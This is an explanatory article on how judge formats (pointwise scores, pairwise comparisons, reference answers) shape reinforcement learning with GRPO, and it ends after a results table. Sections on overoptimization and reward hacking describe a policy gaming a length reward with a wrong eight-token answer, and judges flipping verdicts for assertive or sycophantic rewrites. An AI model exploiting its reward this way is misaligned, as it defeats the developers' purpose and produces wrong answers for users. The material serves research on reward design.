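# Absolute scores, comparisons and reference answers: how the judging format shapes reinforcement learning from language-model judges

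## What a judge returns and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model roughly as follows. The model, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. Some procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with the known solution. Most requests to a language model can't be checked this way. Nobody has a rule for recognising a clear explanation, for example. Even in mathematics, a correct matrix or piecewise function can be written in many forms, and Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found a widely used rule-based checker fragile on such answers.

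Developers can then have a second language model, the judge, grade each response, and its verdict becomes a reward. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It grew out of the older practice of fitting a scalar reward model to human choices between pairs of responses. A scalar reward model is also a language model, but an extra output layer makes it produce a single number instead of text. A judge typically writes some reasoning and then a verdict. In the set-up of Aggarwal and colleagues, the judge produces a reasoning trace and a score, but training uses only the score, so an observation in the reasoning affects the policy only if it changes the score.

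### One prompt in three formats

Suppose the prompt is "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?" and the policy has written two responses. One reads, "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky." The other reads, "Blue light bounces around in the air more than other colours do." Both are right, and the longer one explains more.

A pointwise score is a grade that a judge gives one response without seeing any others. On a scale of 1 to 10, a judge might give the fuller answer 8 and, in a separate call, the looser one 6. The score needs little conversion to serve as a reward. In one of the training runs in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded responses on a Likert scale (a short set of ordered grades), and a linear mapping converted each grade into a reward.

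In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and returns a verdict on which is better, here presumably the fuller one. Training needs a number for each response, so the developer has to add a rule that converts verdicts into rewards. A simple rule is to use the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a response wins against the other responses that the policy sampled for the same prompt in the same training step. Aggarwal and colleagues use a similar rule. Their judge scores both responses in a pair, and a response's reward is its average score over all its pairs. They run every pair in both orders because a response's position in the judge's prompt can sway the verdict. Judging four responses this way requires twelve calls to the judge, compared with four for pointwise scoring.

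The judge can also grade a response against a reference answer, which the developer puts in the judge's prompt. For the sky question, the reference answer might be "Air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones." If the criterion is correctness, both responses match it and earn a 1, although one explains more. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes two ways to turn such a verdict into a reward. The binary reward is either 0 or 1, while the soft reward is the probability, anywhere between 0 and 1, that the judge assigned to the first token of its output. For an essay or a letter, the reference can be an example of good quality rather than the one correct answer, and the judge grades how well the response compares with it.

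A developer can combine the formats, for example by showing the judge two responses and a reference answer at once. The framework of Aggarwal and colleagues allows for this.

### Three things called "reference"

The literature is careless with the word "reference", and the confusion matters because the things it covers do different jobs.

| Term | What it is | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline response | An opponent that the policy's response must beat; it may be mediocre or wrong | The judge, in a pairwise comparison |
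| Reference answer | The standard to grade by, either a correct answer or an example of good quality | The judge, whether it sees one response or several |
| Reference policy | The frozen starting model from which the policy should not drift too far | The training algorithm; the judge never sees it |

Aggarwal and colleagues use "reference" for all three roles. They call the correct answer a "reference" and the frozen model the "reference model", and in a version of their pairwise scheme that needs fewer comparisons, they pick one sibling at random "as a reference" and pair every other response with it. A response that beats this sibling may still be wrong, whereas a response that matches a correct reference answer is right, provided the judge has read both properly. "Baseline" also has two meanings. It can be an opposing response, but in reinforcement learning generally it is a number that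 the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

Developers' technical reports mostly describe pointwise scoring, with a reference answer where one exists. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's open-weight models, lists three sources of reward for a training stage that spans more than 20 tasks: fixed rules, grades from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a reference answer in its prompt, and, for queries without a reference answer, a scalar reward model fitted to human preference data. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar division, in which a reward model checks free-form answers against a known solution if there is one and otherwise uses only the question and the response. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that writes long research reports and is rewarded mainly by a judge trained to apply rubrics, which are weighted lists of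 criteria; grading on the full list with a large general model would have taken dozens of calls per report. In these accounts, comparisons are used only indirectly, in the preference data behind a reward model, while direct pairwise rewards appear in research papers such as the one by Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta. The record is thin and partly old, and a laboratory's silence about a method is weak evidence that it does not use it.

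### From rewards to advantages

Whatever the format, the judge's work ends in a list of numbers, one for each response. Much current work passes that list to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect, and then credits a response for doing better than the prediction. GRPO drops that network and uses the siblings as the yardstick. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, the judge or reward model supplies rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

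$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{SD}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\operatorname{SD}(r)$ is their standard deviation.

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single step.

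If a pointwise judge gives four responses to the sky question scores of 7, 7, 8 and 6, the mean is 7. The deviations from the mean are 0, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing each deviation by this gives advantages of 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. (An implementation that divides the sum of the squares by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.82 and advantages of ±1.22 for the last two responses.) Training moves the policy toward the response that scored 8 and away from the one that scored 6. The two responses that scored 7 contribute nothing, even though 7 out of 10 is a good score.

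A pointwise judge grades on an absolute scale, but GRPO learns only from the differences between scores within a group. Scores of 3, 3, 4 and 2 produce the same update as scores of 7, 7, 8 and 6, so the update doesn't reflect whether the group as a whole was good or poor. If all four responses receive a 7, every deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Win rates don't measure the group's overall quality to begin with, because each comparison produces one win and the average over a full round of comparisons is always one half.

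Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 6.9 also give advantages of 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, so a tenth of a point pushes the policy as hard as a full point did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts whose responses vary little. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) writes its advantage as the reward minus the group mean. But omitting the division also reduces the weight of rare successes on hard prompts. If one response in a group of 64 is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, standard GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half are correct. Without the division, the two figures are 0.98 and 0.5, so the rare success loses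 most of its extra weight. That weight is useful when the rewards are reliable, but when they come from a noisy judge, the division can turn a meaningless tenth of a point into a full-sized update.

The same indifference to level appears in the way developers fit scalar reward models. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one number and derives win probabilities from the differences:

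$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores two points higher has an 88% chance, wherever the scores fall on the scale. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that fitting this model constrains only relative differences between rewards. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as a good match for reward models because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, and GRPO uses their scores only to make such comparisons. Giving each response a single score also forces the preferences into a ranking, so the model cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

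So far nothing limits how far the policy travels in pursuit of reward. Most recipes therefore add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy's distribution over responses differs from the reference policy's: sample responses from the policy, take the logarithm of how much more likely each is under the policy than under the reference policy, and average. Training then maximises

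$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the price of drifting. PPO recipes commonly subtract the penalty from the reward of each token. GRPO puts it into the training objective separately, which leaves the advantages untouched, and *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Its iterative version also resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round, so "frozen" there means frozen for one round.

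### Proxy reward and gold reward

Drift is a worry because the judge's score only approximates what the developer wants. The proxy reward is the reward used in training, and the gold reward is the better measure of quality it stands in for, such as the considered opinion of many people. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the word more strictly, only for the stretch in which the gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

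Measuring this with people is expensive because each checkpoint of each training run would need new human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits them with introducing this design. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. They scored the results with the gold model, which the policy had never trained against.

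The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the distance travelled as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ from the initial policy, and tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling the policy itself stays fixed: it writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. The gold score then follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant and has no connection with the KL price above.) They chose the formula on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, so its success at the far end was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning the curve is $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls, but more slowly.

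Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and that the fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

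Random noise in the proxy does not explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that the proxy places two points above average is then, in expectation, one point above average in gold reward, so more proxy reward still means more gold reward. A fall requires something else, such as errors that the policy can find and repeat. Li and colleagues give the standard formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

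Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The reasoning is simple. $M$ comparisons can inform the proxy about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of $\log m$. On this law, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 22%, and letting the policy drift much further than $\log M$ invites overoptimization. The formula fitted their measurements closely, though they tested best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of responses and did not run GRPO.

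Neither experiment compares judging formats, because every proxy is a scalar model that scores one response at a time. The gold reward also comes from a model. Only the method carries over to judges: training on one measure, checking against a better one, and watching for the point where the two scores diverge.

Three questions apply to any format: whether it leaves differences among responses to the same prompt for the policy to learn from, whether those differences reflect quality, and how the policy could gain reward without quality. If four sky answers all match the reference answer, they leave no differences to learn from. When scores do differ, GRPO gives the gap between a 7 and an 8 the same weight whether the higher-scoring response is better or the judge just favors long sentences. Li and colleagues showed that a policy can gain reward without quality even when there is no judge.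 They trained a small Qwen model on the sum of two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens, and asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A version trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The version trained on the sum replied "1" in eight tokens, which was wrong but met the length limit.

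## The case for scoring each response on its own

The plainest argument for pointwise scores is that they need fewer judge calls when the group of responses is large. Scoring $n$ responses separately takes $n$ calls, whereas comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, or twice that if the developer runs each pair in both orders. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GRPO group of 10 responses, which takes 10 scores or 45 comparisons. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to pairwise judges, and its lay summary puts the number of comparisons for 100 responses at nearly 5,000.

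| Responses to one prompt | Pointwise calls | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Each comparison also requires a longer call because the judge reads two responses. Yu and colleagues consider a full round of comparisons infeasible with judges that reason at length before each verdict.

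A judge can compare responses without judging every pair. Yu and colleagues built a listwise judge, which reads the whole group in one call and scores each response, though Song and colleagues object that these scores can shift when the rest of the list changes. A pairwise judge can run a knockout tournament, which takes roughly $n\log n$ comparisons, or compare each response with one other response from the group, which takes about $n$. Song and colleagues complain that nobody has stated how much performance this last method gives up. The amount of computation is therefore a decisive argument against comparing every pair, but a much weaker one against these shortcuts.

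A score also records how good a response is, and not only how it did against its siblings. GRPO makes no use of that overall level, but a developer can use it to monitor training. Unlike the average win rate, the average score from a frozen judge can rise as the policy improves, and Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, plotted it over training beside the policy's benchmark results. (A rising score may of course be overoptimization.)

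Scores are also easier to combine with other rewards. Suppose a developer subtracts half a point from any response that exceeds a length limit. On a ten-point scale, a long response must be half a point better to offset the penalty, regardless of how many other responses are in its group. With win rates, adjacent places in a strict ranking are a third apart in a group of four and a seventh apart in a group of eight. The same penalty is therefore equivalent to one and a half places in the smaller group and three and a half in the larger one, regardless of how much the responses differ in judged quality.

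### What a side-by-side view does to an irrelevant difference

Advocates of pointwise scores also argue that comparisons make judges easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by rewriting responses to add three distractor features that should not affect the verdict: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more elaborate wording) and sycophancy (excessive politeness and agreement). The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with about 3 billion and 70 billion parameters in each family. They graded each response from 1 to 7 when scoring pointwise, and when comparing, they saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

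The first set of tests used 400 prompts, each a question with three formatting instructions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or certain required keywords. The judges were told to assess only compliance with these instructions, which a program could check. When two responses complied equally and only one had a distractor, the right verdict was a tie. The absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% and tended to pick the response with the distractor.

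Tripathi and colleagues then tested both formats on pairs in which one response followed all three instructions and the other broke one, two or all three. Both formats usually identified the compliant response, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the faulty response had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, mostly in pairs where that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the absolute scores barely changed.

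The main figures come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older models. No program can check these answers, so the experiment measured how often a judge's preference changed. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer, and asked again. They instructed o3-mini to leave facts, numbers and even errors unchanged. The preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons, against 9% with absolute scores, and the three distractors gave almost the same rates. Using a larger Llama judge did not help, since the 70-billion-parameter model flipped in 37.8% of comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter one in 32.8%.

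Tripathi and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison itself. If two responses follow the instructions equally well, tone may be the most visible remaining difference, and a judge asked which is better will tend to use it. A judge that sees only the assertive response has no plainer version to compare it with. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of comparison from other differences between the two set-ups. The coarseness of a seven-point scale may explain some of its apparent robustness, since a small boost from tone rarely lifts the losing answer's score above the winner's. It can't explain all of it, because the same scale still separated compliant responses from faulty ones.

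A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed steeply under pairwise judging and moved less under absolute scoring. But the three lowest-ranked models under absolute scoring included GPT-4, which would put it below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model. If that is right, absolute scoring gave a more stable but less accurate ranking than pairwise judging.

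These experiments test evaluation rather than training, since the rewrites were fixed in advance and no policy was trained against the judge. A policy may still find many ways to exploit a judge with a 9% flip rate. GRPO also magnifies small score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so even a bias too slight to flip a verdict can push the policy toward assertiveness.

### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

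Most public preference data consist of pairs in which someone marked one response as better, rather than scores for each response. Song and colleagues' intergroup relative preference modeling (IRPM) uses reinforcement learning to train a pointwise judge without those scores.

For each pair, the judge scores the preferred response several times and the rejected response several times, always seeing one response and writing a critique before the score. Let $s^c_i$ be the $i$-th score of the preferred response and $\bar{s}^{\,r}$ the mean score of the rejected one. In the best-performing version, the judge's reward for that score is

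$$r^c_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s^c_i>\bar{s}^{\,r}+\delta,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the rule for the rejected response is the mirror image: its score must fall below the preferred response's mean by more than $\delta$. The margin $\delta$ is zero for pairs that the human annotators labelled "better" and one point for "much better".

Suppose the judge scores the preferred response 8, 7, 6 and 8, with a mean of 7.25, and the rejected one 6, 8, 5 and 5, with a mean of 6. With no margin, the judge receives a reward of −1 for giving the preferred response a 6, which is not above the rejected mean, and −1 for giving the rejected response an 8, which is above the preferred mean. The other six scores each receive +1. GRPO then computes advantages separately for the two responses and makes the critiques and scores that received +1 more likely.

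The method extends the Bradley–Terry model to a judge whose score varies from call to call. Song and colleagues also tried the more literal extension, which rewards each score with its average Bradley–Terry win probability against the other response's scores, but training collapsed. Unlike the ±1 rule, that reward keeps growing as the gap widens, even after the order is right, and GRPO's normalisation amplified the spread until the scores reached the extremes.

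Song and colleagues found a pairwise judge slightly more accurate than IRPM when both had 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same 21,000 pairs. Averaged over two benchmarks, the pairwise judge was right 77.7% of the time, IRPM 77.1% and a scalar Bradley–Terry model 71.6%. With 8-billion-parameter judges and equal sampling budgets during training, the pairwise judge led IRPM at all three budgets, by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

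Song and colleagues then used several judges to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The policy began at 47.9%. Training with one IRPM score per response raised it to 54.0%, more than training with a scalar reward model or with RRM, a pairwise judge. IRPM overtook RM-R1, another pairwise judge, only when they averaged four scores per response, which brought the policy to 56.6%. For a group of eight responses, single scores take 8 calls, while RRM took 32 because it compared each response with four others. Averaging four scores per response also takes 32 calls, so the version of IRPM that beat RM-R1 needed as many calls as RRM.

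The judges in that comparison also differed in their training data, so the result can't be credited to the format alone. Song and colleagues did match the data, base model and hardware when they measured time:

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
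| IRPM (pointwise) | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM saved 39 hours overall compared with RM-R1, and a developer who reuses the judge saves 61 hours on each later run of this kind. The scalar model was faster still, but it gives no written reasons for its scores.

CE-RM, a judge with 4 billion parameters, also learns pointwise scoring from pairs, but it writes its grading criteria from the prompt alone, before seeing any response, and grades every response to that prompt by the same list. Hu and colleagues first tried this with an existing model, Qwen3-Max. Shared criteria raised accuracy over separate criteria for each response by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt and by 1.5 points on one with six. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which strong language models judge the answers. Training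 with CE-RM as the judge raised the policy's score from 66.5 to 77.6, while training with a similar judge that wrote separate criteria for each response raised it to 72.1. The experiment didn't compare CE-RM with any pairwise judge, so it supports shared criteria more than pointwise scoring.

### The loss and the query are separate choices

IRPM learns from comparisons but scores one response at a time during policy training. A reward model can be trained with a pairwise loss (the error that training minimises) and still score responses pointwise. Scalar Bradley–Terry models are also trained and used this way.

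Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study only the loss. They assume that the developer already has numerical rewards for several responses to each prompt and wants to fit a function $f$ to them. The pointwise method minimises the squared error of each score, $(f(x,y_i)-r_i)^2$. The pairwise method minimises the squared error of each difference between responses to the same prompt,

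$$\big[(f(x,y_i)-f(x,y_j))-(r_i-r_j)\big]^2.$$

The analysis assumes that the true reward has two parts, $r^*(x,y)=f^*(x,y)+b^*(x)$. The second part depends only on the prompt, and might come from raters who mark every answer to a legal question two points low. This offset doesn't change which answer is better, because it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. The pointwise method still has to fit the offset, and if the chosen family of functions can't represent it, trying to fit it can distort the estimate of $f^*$.

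For a finite family of functions, the pointwise method's error bound contains a term for this mismatch that more data does not remove, while the pairwise method's bound has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise method picks inferior responses and the pairwise method picks the best ones with near certainty. For linear functions, neither method is always better. Differences remove the bias but can be noisier, because when all the sampled responses to a prompt are equally good, their differences contain only noise, while their absolute scores still carry information. In simulations without any offset, the pointwise method did better when informative pairs were rare, but a large enough offset reversed the result.

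Lee and colleagues also fitted linear scorers to a language model's internal representations of its responses, using rewards from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, the scorers trained with the pairwise loss picked better responses under all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, they reduced the gap to the best attainable reward by 10% to 24%.

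Both losses produce a function that scores one response at a time, so none of this favours a pairwise judge during policy training. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry loss to future work, so their theorems don't directly cover how most developers fit reward models.

### The objection about scale

The main objection to pointwise judges is that a score given in isolation has no stable scale, because nothing in the call to the judge defines what a 7 means. Tripathi and colleagues, who favour absolute scoring, concede that it can miss subtle differences and that raters use the same scale differently. Yu and colleagues argue that absolute scoring overlooks relative differences between responses and so leads to a shallower understanding of preferences.

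Defenders reply that training needs much less than a universal scale. Write a judge's score as $s_i=q_i+b+e_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality of the response, $b$ is an offset shared by all responses to the prompt, and $e_i$ is the error of that particular call. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves

$$s_i-\bar{s}=(q_i-\bar{q})+(e_i-\bar{e}).$$

A judge that scores every poem too low by the same amount doesn't harm a policy learning to write poems, because the offset cancels out. Song and colleagues make a similar point about training the judge. IRPM's rewards depend on the ranking of two responses to the same prompt, so shifting the whole scale matters little.

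Errors that vary from call to call don't cancel. If a judge gives the same response 7 in one call and 8 in the next, GRPO treats the difference as real. Shared criteria reduce this noise. When Hu and colleagues had models score responses repeatedly, writing new criteria each time, the variance was 1.42 for the untrained model and 0.44 for CE-RM. Averaging several scores also reduces noise, and it breaks many ties. The average of four independent scores has a quarter of the variance of a single score, and using four from CE-RM raised the trained policy's Arena-Hard score from 75.7 to 78.3 in groups of four. Scoring each response four times takes 16 calls for a group of that size, while comparing each pair once takes six.

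The reply also weakens part of the original case. IRPM never compares responses to different prompts during training, so a 7 for a poem may not mean the same as a 7 for a proof. Tracking the average score on a fixed set of prompts still works, because each prompt's offset stays the same between training steps. Discarding every response that scores below 5, whatever the prompt, is much less safe. Hu and colleagues suggest calibrating the judge with a small set of responses that have reliable scores, but they trained CE-RM without one.

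## When coarse scores tie and reach the top of the scale

GRPO learns from score differences among the responses to a prompt, so an offset shared by all of them does no harm, but a tie leaves nothing to learn from. Integer scales produce many ties. If four responses are worth 8.6, 8.9, 9.2 and 9.4 and the judge rounds to whole points, all four get a 9. Training makes ties more frequent because it pushes every response toward the same top grade.

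### How a ten-point scale loses its signal

The invented scores below follow one prompt through training, with eight responses at each stage.

| Stage | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 1.22 | From −1.63 to 1.63 |
| Later | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.50 | −2 for the 8, 2 for the 10, 0 for the rest |
| Near the top | 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | −2.65 for the 9, 0.38 for each 10 |
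| At the top | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | All 0 |

Early in training, six of the eight responses have a nonzero advantage. Later, only two do, one scored 8 and the other 10, and the update depends on them. Near the top of the scale, a single 9 is the only score that differs from the rest. When all eight responses get a 10, every advantage is zero, but the developer has still paid for eight responses and eight judge calls. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

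How often scores tie at the top of the scale depends on how often a response gets the top grade. Suppose each response gets it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two responses both get it with probability $q^2$, and all eight in a group get it with probability $q^8$. The policy must therefore write an average of $1/(1-q^8)$ groups to produce one in which at least one response scores below the top.

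| $q$ | Chance that all eight get the top grade | Groups written per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 12.9 |

Between $q=0.9$ and $q=0.99$, the share of usable groups falls from 57% to 8%. Larger groups help only a little. At $q=0.99$, a group of 16 still ties 85% of the time and requires twice as many responses. Real prompts also differ in difficulty, which makes ties more common than if every prompt had the average $q$. If half the prompts always earn the top grade and the other half earn it 80% of the time, the average is 0.9, but 58% of groups tie.

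Groups whose scores don't all tie may not be informative either. Suppose four responses score 9, 9, 9 and 8. The mean is 8.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each 9 gets an advantage of 0.58 and the 8 gets −1.73. This update is sound if the last response is worse than the others, but the whole update is a mistake if that response is just as good and the judge scored it too low.

Such mistakes make up a larger share of the signal as the policy improves. Suppose a judge marks down every inferior response and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. If 5% of responses are inferior, about one in six of its low marks is a mistake, and that share rises to about two in three when only 0.5% are inferior.

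### Reward variance and the speed of training

An exact tie is the extreme case of low reward variance. For a given prompt, this variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn from the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar rewards to the responses the policy is likely to write, both the proxy reward and the gold reward rise slowly, however accurately the model ranks those responses.

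In symbols, let $t_\gamma$ be the time at which the policy's expected reward has risen by $\gamma$. The reward here can be either the proxy or the gold reward. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training and the average runs over the training prompts $x$. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the price of drifting from the reference policy, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. Because of the cube root, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. For a judge that uses only the top two grades, one point apart, the variance is $q(1-q)$. It falls from 0.09 at $q=0.9$ to about 0.01 at $q=0.99$, which roughly doubles the minimum time.

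The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks as the reward variance falls. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient can't grow back quickly and the policy stays near its starting point. The result gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, and the proof assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps.

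Accuracy doesn't help because it counts only how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, so a model can be perfectly accurate while giving nearly the same reward to every likely response. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly if it scores one good response far above the rest. They also prove that a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly equal rewards to another policy's likely responses. Even within a single training run, a judge that separated the early policy's responses may not separate those of the improved policy.

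In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several proxy rewards. The gold reward was ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. They trained five of the proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from an existing dataset. They made the sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores while keeping their ranking. All rewards were on a common scale.

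| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted only to the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy fitted only to the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

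After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. Razin and colleagues deliberately made one of them accurate but low in variance, which helps to explain the negative correlation with accuracy.

High reward variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but this did not carry over to the gold reward.

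The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their scores. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold in practice for GRPO, which does divide. This division should remove part of the problem by magnifying small gaps, but it can't help when scores tie exactly. It also magnifies the judge's errors, so when the judge's scores are nearly equal, noise may be a bigger problem for GRPO than slow learning.

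### Ceilings in the scale and ceilings in the judge

A group of responses can tie because whole-number grades are too coarse to record differences the judge can detect, because the judge can't detect the differences, or because the responses are equally good. In the last case, the developer needs harder prompts.

To find out whether the coarse scale is causing the ties, a developer can ask the judge to score each response several times to one decimal place. If the responses keep much the same order each time, the coarse scale was hiding differences. If the order keeps changing, finer scores will mostly record noise. A stable order can still reflect a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

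The scale can't have been the cause in one experiment from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions, using GRPO with groups of four, and varied only the judge, which checked each response against a list of criteria. Some judges were probes, small classifiers that read the judge model's internal state and returned the probability that a response met a criterion. The reward was a weighted average of these probabilities, so it could take any value between 0 and 1. Another judge wrote a verdict of 1 or 0 on each criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels for fitting the probes and graded the trained policies.

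| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Trained policy's score | Mean reward at step 800 | Standard deviation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.102 |

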